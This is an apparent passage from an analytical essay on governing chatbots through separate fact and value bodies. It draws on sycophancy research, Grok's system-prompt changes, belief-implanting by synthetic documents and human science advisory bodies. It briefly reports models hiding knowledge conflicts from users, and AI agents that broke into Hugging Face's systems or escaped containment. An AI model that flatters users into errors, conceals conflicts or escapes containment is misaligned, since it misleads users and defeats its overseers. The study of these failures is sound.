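A two-body design is still possible given these results, but it can't guarantee that unanimous wishes will always prevail. Its charter has to specify which agreements may override the procedure. Levi's test seems a reasonable standard. If employers and the union would both still want a rule after swapping probabilities, the chatbot should follow it. If not, the bodies can reject the rule, provided they publish the conflicting expectations behind the agreement.

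The value body also has to defer to the fact body on the facts. Dietrich and List show that the contradiction goes away if even one participant adopts the others' judgments on the others' questions or, under some further conditions, has no opinion on them. In practice, the value body can do this by writing conditional instructions in advance, such as "warn users if the expected loss is above 3% of restaurant jobs". Its members would then have no reason to vote on how many jobs they expect to disappear.

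The theorems don't supply the weights, so somebody has to decide how much the employers' values count against the union's. The example also relied on the unstated assumption that −2 means the same to both. The theorems don't specify which experts a fact body should give more weight either, though on the minimum wage that choice may largely determine the estimate.

Two sides can agree on a conditional instruction only because they expect different facts. The employers might accept the 3% threshold because they expect losses of 5%, and the union because it expects 1%. That may be the best time to get them to agree, since neither knows who will win. But when the fact body publishes its estimate, one of them will find that it has agreed to a rule whose result it opposes, and the easiest way out will be to attack the estimate.

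## Whether a model's factual claims can be set independently of its conduct

A fact body and a value body can govern the same model only if each can change its part without changing the other's. Suppose the fact body has estimated that an $18 minimum wage would eliminate 2% of a state's restaurant jobs, and the value body then asks the developer to make the chatbot kinder to users who are worried about work. If the kinder chatbot tells waiters that nobody will lose a job, the value body has unintentionally overruled the estimate. Developers usually make both kinds of change by adjusting the same parameters or instructions, so it takes experiments to find out whether a model's factual claims and conduct can be changed separately.

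### From conduct to facts

In the most direct test, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

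| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so an extra 7.4 points is a lot. Retraining alone didn't cause the increase. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge. Warmth seems to have changed the models' answers to people more than their underlying knowledge. A fact body that relied on the standard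 tests would therefore have missed the increase in errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. The study's main tests also had clear right answers. If a warmer chatbot started giving lower estimates of job losses, nobody could be as confident that the new estimates were wrong.

A model's tone and its factual claims don't always change together, though. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, had 14 models answer questions, challenged the answers, and sorted the 32,340 replies to the challenges. The models apologised to, praised or otherwise validated the user in 85% of replies but kept their original claim in 65%. Even when a model explicitly apologised, it kept the claim 59% of the time. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Keeping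 a claim is good only if the claim was right, and the study compared finished models rather than testing the effects of training. Still, it suggests that a developer can make a model polite without making it abandon its claims when challenged.

How much conduct training affects factual judgments also depends on the training recipe. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models whether claims PolitiFact had checked were true, and varied the supposed poster's job. Two of the models started from the same version of Llama. The one Meta post-trained became no more likely to doubt line cooks and warehouse workers, while the one trained with an open recipe called Tülu-3 became more likely to doubt them, by less than one percentage point. Internally, another model trained with much the same recipe encoded the job equally well before and after training, but after training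 a lower-status job pushed its answer towards "false" instead of "true". None of the seven commercial models they tested in October 2026 doubted lower-status posters more. This problem is much smaller than warmth, but a developer could easily introduce it without noticing.

### Grok's instructions

A developer can also change a chatbot's conduct by rewriting its system prompt, which takes minutes. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X, so people noticed when its answers changed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek 2025, PolitiFact) describes several incidents. In February 2025 Grok told users it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added the instruction thinking it would help, and the company removed it. In May Grok started mentioning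 "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok and promised to publish the system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring, SpaceDaily reported.

These were instructions about what to say or which evidence to ignore, so it is not surprising that they changed factual answers. The July case is more informative because the instruction sounds like a rule about manner. xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and within days Grok had praised Hitler. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had also cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in telling a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

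*The New York Times* tested the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said under the May prompt that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics, but under the July prompt it claimed the data indicated that the left had been. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the instructions probably caused most of the slant.

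But the same July prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which is a rule about evidence, so the test can't show which sentence changed the answer about violence. One short document can easily mix the two kinds of rule. If two bodies shared responsibility for a system prompt, each would want to review every line the other added.

The instructions were also imprecise. By 11 July they had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). Although xAI controlled the whole system, it couldn't move all the answers in the direction Musk seemed to want.

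Musk had also asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Anyone who chooses training facts for their political slant will need someone else to check that they are true.

### From facts to conduct

Training a model on plain facts may also affect its politics, which a fact body might not expect. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models, which score possible answers during post-training. They trained small models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they could find. The 12 resulting reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political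 statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

Nobody knows quite why the models lean left. Fulay and colleagues checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared some habits of wording, and found that this could explain the result for only one of the four sets. Some of the lean may reflect accuracy, since one side's statements on a topic like climate change may fit the science better. The lean also varied by topic. Adding each topic's effect to the overall lean gives −0.23 for labour unions, +0.03 for taxation and −0.01, or almost no lean, for the minimum wage, where a negative number favours the left.

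The largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Later work makes the cause and size of the lean it found harder to judge. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the political content of their training data, so the lean may have existed before anyone trained the models for truth. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a political test of eight models under 300 different set-ups. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the measured position depended heavily on the language, the answer format and the wording of the instructions. Settling whether a fact body had tilted a model would therefore take much more than a single before-and-after test.

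If training for truth does give a model a political slant, the value body might try to correct it afterwards. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat matched left-wing and right-wing topics alike, using only about 1,000 prompts. Its score for even-handed framing rose from 21% to 62% and its score for helpfulness from 52% to 95%, both higher than those of any frontier model they tested. These are impressive gains in conduct, but neither score measures whether the answers are true.

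The training method could also distort facts. For each topic, Phan and colleagues wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer in advance, and gave the highest framing reward to answers midway between the two. Suppose the left-leaning answer says that a wage rise will eliminate no jobs, the right-leaning one says it will eliminate 10% of jobs, and the best estimate is 2%. A judge that doesn't separate framing from content might reward the model for moving its estimate towards 5%. The value body could avoid this by fixing the figures first and rewarding balance only in how the model presents them.

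### Implanting a fact

A fact body will sometimes need to change what a model has already learned, for example when new studies overturn an old estimate. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers can do this, using 24 false statements so that the researchers could tell whether the change had worked. The most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the statement were true.

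After training on invented documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. A false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The models mostly kept their false beliefs when another model argued against them over several turns, and they often argued back with details from the documents. The exceptions were beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still spot the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

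This mostly helps a fact body that has its facts right, since a corrected job-loss estimate should carry through to a restaurant owner's budget as well as to direct questions about wages. It does harm if a faction captures the body, because a false employment figure is much more plausible than a false law of gravity and would probably persist. The method can also affect conduct. The model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions unless Slocum and colleagues marked the synthetic documents with a tag and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text.

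*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a more serious side effect, in which teaching a model a false fact can worsen its general conduct. It compares two ways of teaching the same false fact: telling the model to assert it, and describing a world in which it is true. The first method worsened conduct more than the second for 11 of the 12 facts. With either method, conduct tended to get worse the more the model still believed the true version after training.

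A fact body therefore faces a tradeoff when it overrules a model. If it orders the model to state the official figure, it may damage the model's behaviour on other subjects. If it surrounds the figure with thousands of supporting documents, the model's conduct suffers less, but a mistaken ruling becomes harder to reverse. The experiments used false facts, so they don't show what happens when the body is right and the model is wrong. But the ruling would still conflict with the model's existing beliefs, and an instruction alone may not resolve that conflict.

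Independence means that a new fact affects conduct only through rules the value body has approved. Suppose the value body has told a chatbot to warn users about losses above 3%. If the fact body raises its estimate of a loss from 2% to 5%, the chatbot should start warning people, because an approved rule requires it. It would be a leak if the new estimate also made the chatbot ruder to union members.

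### The same argument from different sources

It is sometimes hard to tell which body a change belongs to. Loi, who proposed a constitution for how models reason, also ran a preregistered study of how they judge arguments. He took two short texts with opposite positions on each of three subjects: American AI policy, Germany's limit on public debt and Swiss nuclear power. He attributed each text to different organisations and used a separate request for each rating of the argument's strength. The study produced 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator.

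The most striking result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | CODEPINK, an anti-war group | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The first argument gained 0.28 from the College Republicans name, and the second lost 0.02. If Sol simply preferred College Republicans, both should have gained about the same amount. Sol seems to have marked the national-security argument down because it was an odd thing for CODEPINK to say, although the words were the same.

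The study had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it. The organisations differ in fame and expertise as well as politics, and Loi doesn't claim to have isolated the reason for the gap. GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed little of this effect on the pairs he tested. The models also rated how strong an argument was, rather than whether a claim was true.

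Whether a model should consider who is making an argument when judging it would matter to a senator who asked a chatbot to assess a restaurant association's case against a wage rise. The fact body could reasonably say that weighing sources is part of weighing evidence, and the value body could say that treating speakers fairly is a matter of conduct. In an earlier, exploratory round of tests, Loi found the same model writing in one conversation that an argument should stand on its reasoning whoever makes it, and in another that the source is important. The two bodies would have to write this rule together, and it might have the model report separately how good the argument is and how far to trust the person making it.

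### How readily a model guesses

When a model doesn't know something, it can admit that or guess. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 factual questions correctly. On the other 400, one gives 20 wrong answers and declines the rest, while the other gives 240 wrong answers, twelve times as many.

A test that counted only correct answers would miss this difference. But some of the wrong answers may be sincere mistakes, made when the model had good reason to be confident.

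How confident a model must be before it answers is a value choice, so it belongs with the value body. A user playing a quiz may want a guess, while a café owner deciding whether to dismiss an employee probably doesn't. The fact body should measure how often the model is wrong, since that requires knowing the right answers. If a developer made the choice alone, it could let its chatbot guess freely to seem more useful, and describe the resulting errors as gaps in the model's knowledge.

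### Partial remedies

Citing sources is the simplest safeguard. It lets the senator check a job-loss figure and lets an auditor see whether the chatbot always cites the same side. But a slanted model can cite slanted sources, as Grok did with the Heritage Foundation, and most users won't follow the links.

A stronger version would have the chatbot answer from a library of documents that the fact body has approved. The fact body could then update an estimate without retraining the model, which should leave its general conduct unchanged. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. They took facts in health, economics and psychology that five models reliably got right on their own, then gave the models realistic documents that contradicted those facts. In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's false answer most of the time. Across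 these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

So a library does give a fact body a lot of control, but if the approved documents contain a mistake, most users will get it with no sign that the model had learned otherwise. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation shown to users. The value body could require models to disclose such conflicts, which would protect the freedom to dissent that Evans and colleagues wanted. Conduct would still affect which facts reach people. Luo and colleagues found that, on realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high.

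Another remedy is for the model to report a probability separately from its prose. The fact body would check the number, and the value body would decide how the chatbot words it. The evidence is mixed on whether such numbers stay stable when information about the source changes. When AlDahoul and Zaki asked six commercial models how likely a claim was to be false, on a scale from 0 to 100, changing the job of the person who posted it moved the average by less than one point. In Loi's study, changing the source moved Sol's rating of an argument by the equivalent of 28 points. An outside body would also have to rely on the number the model reports, because the six models' interfaces don't reveal the probabilities the models compute internally.

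Re-testing the facts after every change in conduct seems the most useful remedy, provided the tests resemble real conversations. They should include users who are sad and users who are confidently wrong, since warmth reduced accuracy most in those cases. They should also allow for random shifts in the model's behaviour. AlDahoul and Zaki measured how much training changed a model's reaction to a poster's star sign or favourite colour, and counted an effect of the poster's job only if it was clearly larger than those changes.

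This test works even on a contested question, because it needs no agreed answer. The fact body can record the model's estimate of job losses before the value body's change and ask again afterwards, in many wordings. If the estimate has moved from 2% to 1% and no new study has appeared, the change in conduct has altered the model's factual claims, whichever number is closer to the truth. The developer would have to run the test when it changes the system prompt as well as when it retrains the model. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts, and people could read the July ones, but Grok still praised Hitler.

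When a test does find a leak, the developer will probably have to train for both aims at once. Phan and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for balance learned to hedge and refuse, while one rewarded only for helpfulness learned to adopt whatever stance the user asked for. They therefore multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness reward, so that a useless answer got no reward even if it was balanced. A developer could multiply rewards for warmth and accuracy in the same way, so that a kind but false answer would get no reward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly but consider it an open question whether a model can keep both.

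Joint training would also change the two bodies' work, because each would write a test and the developer would train one model to pass both. Neither body could then finish its work alone. They would need to agree beforehand on how far the model's factual estimates may move before the fact body can block a change in tone. If they allowed no movement, the fact body could veto almost any change in conduct, since retraining always moves some answers a little.

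## How science advisory bodies have fared on politically charged questions

Governments have long paid institutions to establish facts for others to act on, and a few of them study questions as contested as the minimum wage. When the findings became inconvenient, politicians tried to change who did the work, what was compared, how the results were worded or when they were published.

### The minimum wage at the Congressional Budget Office

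The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is probably the closest thing to a fact body on the minimum wage. It estimates the costs and effects of proposed laws and makes no recommendations. In 2019 it estimated that a federal minimum wage of $15 by 2025 would raise pay for 17 million workers, lift 1.3 million people out of poverty and put 1.3 million workers out of a job. It was open about the uncertainty in the job-loss estimate, giving a two-thirds chance that the losses would fall between about zero and 3.7 million.

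By February 2021 Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress and wanted to pass a similar minimum wage increase. The CBO estimated that it would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Supporters of the bill disputed the estimate, and opponents could quote the first number without the second. But the CBO didn't withdraw the estimate, and its director got another term in 2023.

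The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) seems to be protected mainly by the fact that both parties need it. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director for four years, and the president can't dismiss the director. Either chamber can, but today's majority will want honest estimates of the other party's bills when it is back in opposition. In 2017 some House Republicans, angry about estimates of their health bill, proposed abolishing the CBO's budget analysis division, and the House rejected the idea by a wide margin. It also helps that the CBO never says whether a minimum wage increase is worth the lost jobs, so a senator can accept its estimate and still vote either way.

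Politicians have still found a way around the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), by choosing the baseline for its estimates. In 2025, Senate Republicans wanted to extend tax cuts that were about to expire. The CBO estimated that the bill would cost about $3.3 trillion over ten years compared with existing law, under which the cuts would end. The senators instead compared it with existing policy, as if the cuts would continue anyway, and on that basis it reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The CBO calculated both figures correctly, but the senators chose which one to use. A fact body for AI could lose control of its job-loss estimates in the same way if someone else chose the baseline.

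### The climate panel and its missing graphs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much bigger say in the wording. Scientists write its long reports, which governments accept as a whole. But governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, as PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* explains. The scientists are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

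In April 2014 representatives of 107 governments spent six days in Berlin on the summary of a report about cutting emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft contained graphs that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Developing countries objected. The Third Pole, a news site covering Asia's environment, cites reports that they thought the graphs would "open the door for industrialised countries" to avoid responsibility for a problem they had largely caused. The graphs were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report.

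The governments disagreed about how to group the countries, not about the emissions data. A graph of total emissions since 1850 would have used equally good data and made Europe and the United States look much worse. The complaint about emphasis was reasonable, but the governments settled it by giving readers less information when they could have added a second graph.

Carbon Brief reported that Robert Stavins, an economist who had coordinated one of the report's chapters, criticised the summary for its omissions. Some of his colleagues disagreed about the remedy. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) opposed insulating the scientists from governments and wanted the two groups to talk more, and earlier. They also thought that government approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports have, as National Geographic (2014) explained.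 That seems right, since a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that her own government has approved. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the work, thought better procedures wouldn't solve the problem, because facts and values were entangled wherever science met policy.

The only concessions in Berlin were in the wording of the summary. They matter a lot for human readers, few of whom open the long report. They might matter less for a chatbot that can search the whole document, unless its developer treats the summary as the authoritative version.

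More recently, the pressure has been on the reports' timetable and funding. Governments have failed six times in a row to agree when the next set should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Much of the argument is about whether the reports should be ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. By delaying them until after that review, governments could keep the findings from informing it without changing the text. The October meeting ended without a deal, and Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, warned that countries might have to plan their next steps without a consensus on questions such as how far warming is reversible. Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, reported that scientists working on the reports had complained of a funding crunch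 in an open letter. AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026) reported on 4 December that the budget dispute had been settled but governments still hadn't agreed on a deadline for the reports.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from the IPCC, along with 65 other international organisations. American scientists can still contribute, and a group of universities had already started nominating authors in the government's place. The administration also loses its say over the wording of the panel's summary, so withdrawal probably harms the panel's budget and standing more than its science.

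### One weedkiller and two verdicts

In response to BSE, or mad cow disease, the European Union assigned food risk assessment and regulatory decisions to separate institutions, an arrangement the Red Book's committee had advised American agencies against. British ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, and left decisions to the European Commission and national governments.

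EFSA's hardest test was glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 EFSA reached what looked like the opposite conclusion from that of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization.

| | IARC, March 2015 | EFSA, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Probably carcinogenic" | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard" |
| Subject | Glyphosate, and products containing it | Glyphosate alone |
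| Rat studies | Significant effects in two | No significant effects |
| Mouse studies | Positive trends in two | The same trends not significant |

The usual explanation is that the two agencies answered different questions. IARC looks for *hazards*, things that could cause cancer in at least some circumstances. EFSA mainly assesses *risk*, which also depends on how much of the substance people encounter. According to Stabroek News' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015), specialists said both agencies were probably right in their own contexts.

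The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't fully explain the disagreement. EFSA's conclusion, quoted in Reuters' *Research agencies in war of words over glyphosate* (2016), is also about a "carcinogenic hazard". The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies only hazards, likewise decided in 2017 that the evidence didn't justify calling glyphosate a carcinogen. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017), by Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues at EFSA and its German partner agency, attributes the disagreement partly to different data and partly to different methods of weighing the evidence.

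The methods involved judgments much like those in Douglas's dioxin case. For example, EFSA (2015) discounted tumours in animals given high doses because those doses might have been generally toxic. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, told the Science Media Centre that how cautious to be under uncertainty depends on value judgments and isn't a scientific question. So even a body designed to leave value judgments to others had to make some itself.

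The quarrel became fairly bad-tempered. EFSA's director described IARC's work as a "first screening", as FoodIngredientsFirst reported, and IARC had to defend itself against a charge of "Facebook science". EFSA kept its members, its mandate and its conclusion, but it lost trust. In 2017, more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and change how the EU approves pesticides. One complaint was that EFSA had relied on company studies that outsiders could not read. An EU court ordered it to release more of them in 2019, and since 2021 a new law has required it to publish the studies that companies submit.

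Separation also let politicians avoid responsibility for their decisions. In 2023, when national governments couldn't reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, the Commission renewed it for ten years and cited EFSA's assessment, although EFSA had never said that the benefits to farmers justified the remaining risk.

A fact body that adopted only one of the two conflicting verdicts on whether glyphosate causes cancer would mislead users who ask a chatbot about it. A better answer would give both conclusions and explain why they differ, which takes about three sentences.

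### The vaccine committee

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should get which vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention makes the final decision, and much insurance coverage depends on it. The committee has always had to judge values as well as facts, because deciding whether every newborn needs a hepatitis B shot means weighing rare infections against cost and rare side effects. One politician, the health secretary, appoints all its members, which is a weakness the Congressional Budget Office doesn't have.

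In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said this would restore public trust. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B shots for newborns and on Covid-19 shots. On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Techdirt, a technology site that is scathing about Kennedy, says he copied Denmark's schedule without going through the committee he had appointed.

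Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts. The administration appealed only the block on the appointees. It may well win, because the chief appeals judge said in October that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking them in his order.

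By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and hadn't met since the ruling. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, gives the example of a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. The Food and Drug Administration had approved it, but the process for telling doctors how to use it had stalled. The court had stopped a committee it considered unbalanced from changing the rules, but it couldn't provide a working replacement.

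To fill the gap, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood vaccine schedule, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. Opponents of an official arbiter prefer roughly this kind of system, with several evaluators. It gave doctors another source of guidance, but it also means that parents in different states can get different official advice about the same vaccine.

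### A web page and the chatbots that read it

In November 2025 the CDC revised its page on autism to say that "Vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" (Stobbe 2025, *CDC Site Now Denies Scientific Conclusion That Vaccines Don't Cause Autism*). A spokesman defended the revision as "gold standard, evidence-based science" (Bloomberg Law, *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*). The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk because of an agreement between two politicians, one of them the senator who chairs the health committee.

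The CDC's stated reason was that studies had not ruled out a link, but no study could rule one out, as with the first claims in Mazur's power-line trial. Without finding new evidence, the CDC had raised the threshold for asserting one claim to a level that almost no medical claim could meet. This is a subtle way to slant a fact body, because each sentence on the page can sound like scientific caution.

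*A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Most people were neither convinced by the claim nor sure that it was false, so an official page could sway them either way.

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing chatbots' answers before and after the CDC's page changed. Researchers have tested whether chatbots will write vaccine disinformation on request, which is a different question. A chatbot that searches the web may well retrieve the page, and the models that Luo and colleagues tested usually deferred to the document they were given. But Anthropic's constitution doesn't require Claude to follow official positions. If a law had made the CDC the fact body for vaccines, every chatbot would have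 had to change its answer the week the page changed.

### The labour statistics chief

President Trump's dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025 looks like a similar attack, but it did less damage. Trump said without evidence that she had rigged the job figures. Five weeks later the bureau, under an acting head, reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August and that the country had lost jobs in June. The White House later withdrew its first choice to replace her, a Heritage Foundation economist whom economists in both parties had criticised.

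The commissioner has little influence over the monthly numbers, because career staff compile them by published methods and the commissioner sees them only when they are final. The vaccine committee produces only its members' judgment, so replacing the members changes the advice. A fact body for AI would do better to resemble the bureau, with written rules and a large permanent staff. This model is harder to apply to job losses from a future wage rise than to last month's employment, because estimating those losses takes more judgment.

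Even the bureau is vulnerable to political pressure in ways that would be hard to see from outside. A new head could change its methods slowly, and staff who saw what happened to McEntarfer may hesitate before publishing a large revision.

### Following the science

In Britain the advisers kept their jobs, but ministers blurred the line between giving advice and making decisions. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", which implied that the advisers were in charge. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) could estimate how many people would die with and without a lockdown, but it had no special authority to decide how many deaths would justify closing schools. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the public inquiry that he had welcomed the slogan at first but that it soon became a "millstone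 round our necks". Scientists also told the inquiry that ministers often hadn't said what they were trying to achieve, which made it hard to give useful advice.

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, did not let ministers pass responsibility to the scientists. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises her view that the response by Britain's four governments was often "too little, too late". She found that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do.

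The advice had faults too. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), prominent critics of the pandemic response, note that Hallett repeatedly describes governments acting on scientific advice that later proved wrong. One example is "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, which seemed to be a reason to delay them. Heneghan and Jefferson reasonably object that she didn't ask why the advisers had failed to challenge such assumptions. Several of the government's own behavioural scientists later denied having proposed behavioural fatigue, so nobody was clearly responsible for a factual claim that may have affected the timing of a lockdown. A fact body that had to sign and publish each claim would at least have had to defend this one.

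Ministers could also decide without asking their scientific advisers. In the summer of 2020 the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals under the Eat Out to Help Out scheme, and the senior scientific advisers didn't see the plan before it was announced. According to the BBC, the inquiry heard that Whitty called it "eat out to help out the virus" and that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, thought it had very probably contributed to deaths. Rishi Sunak, the finance minister at the time, replied that the scheme had prevented "devastating" job losses. He was entitled to weigh jobs against infections, but he did so without an estimate of how many infections the scheme would cause.

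Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) notes that one of Hallett's recommendations is to recruit SAGE's experts openly. That should bring in more points of view and make shared mistakes less likely, but a minister could still launch a scheme without consulting them. Similarly, a value body for AI could tell a chatbot to reassure users about a wage rise before the fact body had estimated its effects, unless the value body's charter required it to wait.

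### Two scientific panels for AI

The United Nations and the European Union have both recently applied this design to AI. Their panels assess the risks of AI systems, and other people decide what to do about those risks. Neither panel rules on what a model may say.

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals. Unlike the IPCC, the panel doesn't need governments to approve its summaries. It cannot inspect companies or demand documents. It still met political opposition early, when the United States voted against appointing its members.

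The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, covering seven areas from economic effects to human rights. On 21 September it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief, which carefully separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

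The panel's leaders have been less careful to separate facts from values. Maria Ressa, one of the two chairs, said at the July launch that the risks were "too high", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). How much risk is too much is a value judgment, even if many people would agree with hers. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. This is another case of inductive risk, and it is hard to see how a panel could discuss it usefully while staying entirely neutral.

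Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need to strike a balance. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He warns that institutions lose their authority when they fail to keep this balance. The UN panel has so far leaned towards independence, which could lead governments to ignore it.

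The EU's panel is closer to real power, since the Commission appointed its experts in June 2026 to help enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and they can formally alert it to systemic risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say when their models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The Commission sends the requests and decides on any penalty, so it and the panel divide the work much as the Commission and EFSA do.

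The experts may also make up for a shortage of staff. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, its unit for evaluating models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small might come to depend heavily on the panel's judgment, as OSHA once depended on NIOSH's. But the Commission chooses the panel's members, so their independence depends partly on the goodwill of the institution they advise.

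Of the subjects on the panel's agenda in November, "harmful manipulation" is the closest to what chatbots tell people. The experts might study whether a model can change users' opinions about the minimum wage by choosing which studies to mention, but they would not decide whether it is allowed to say that a particular rise will eliminate jobs. Both panels are also less than two years old, and neither has had to tell a government something that would make it lose an election.

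## How well the wall between news and opinion holds

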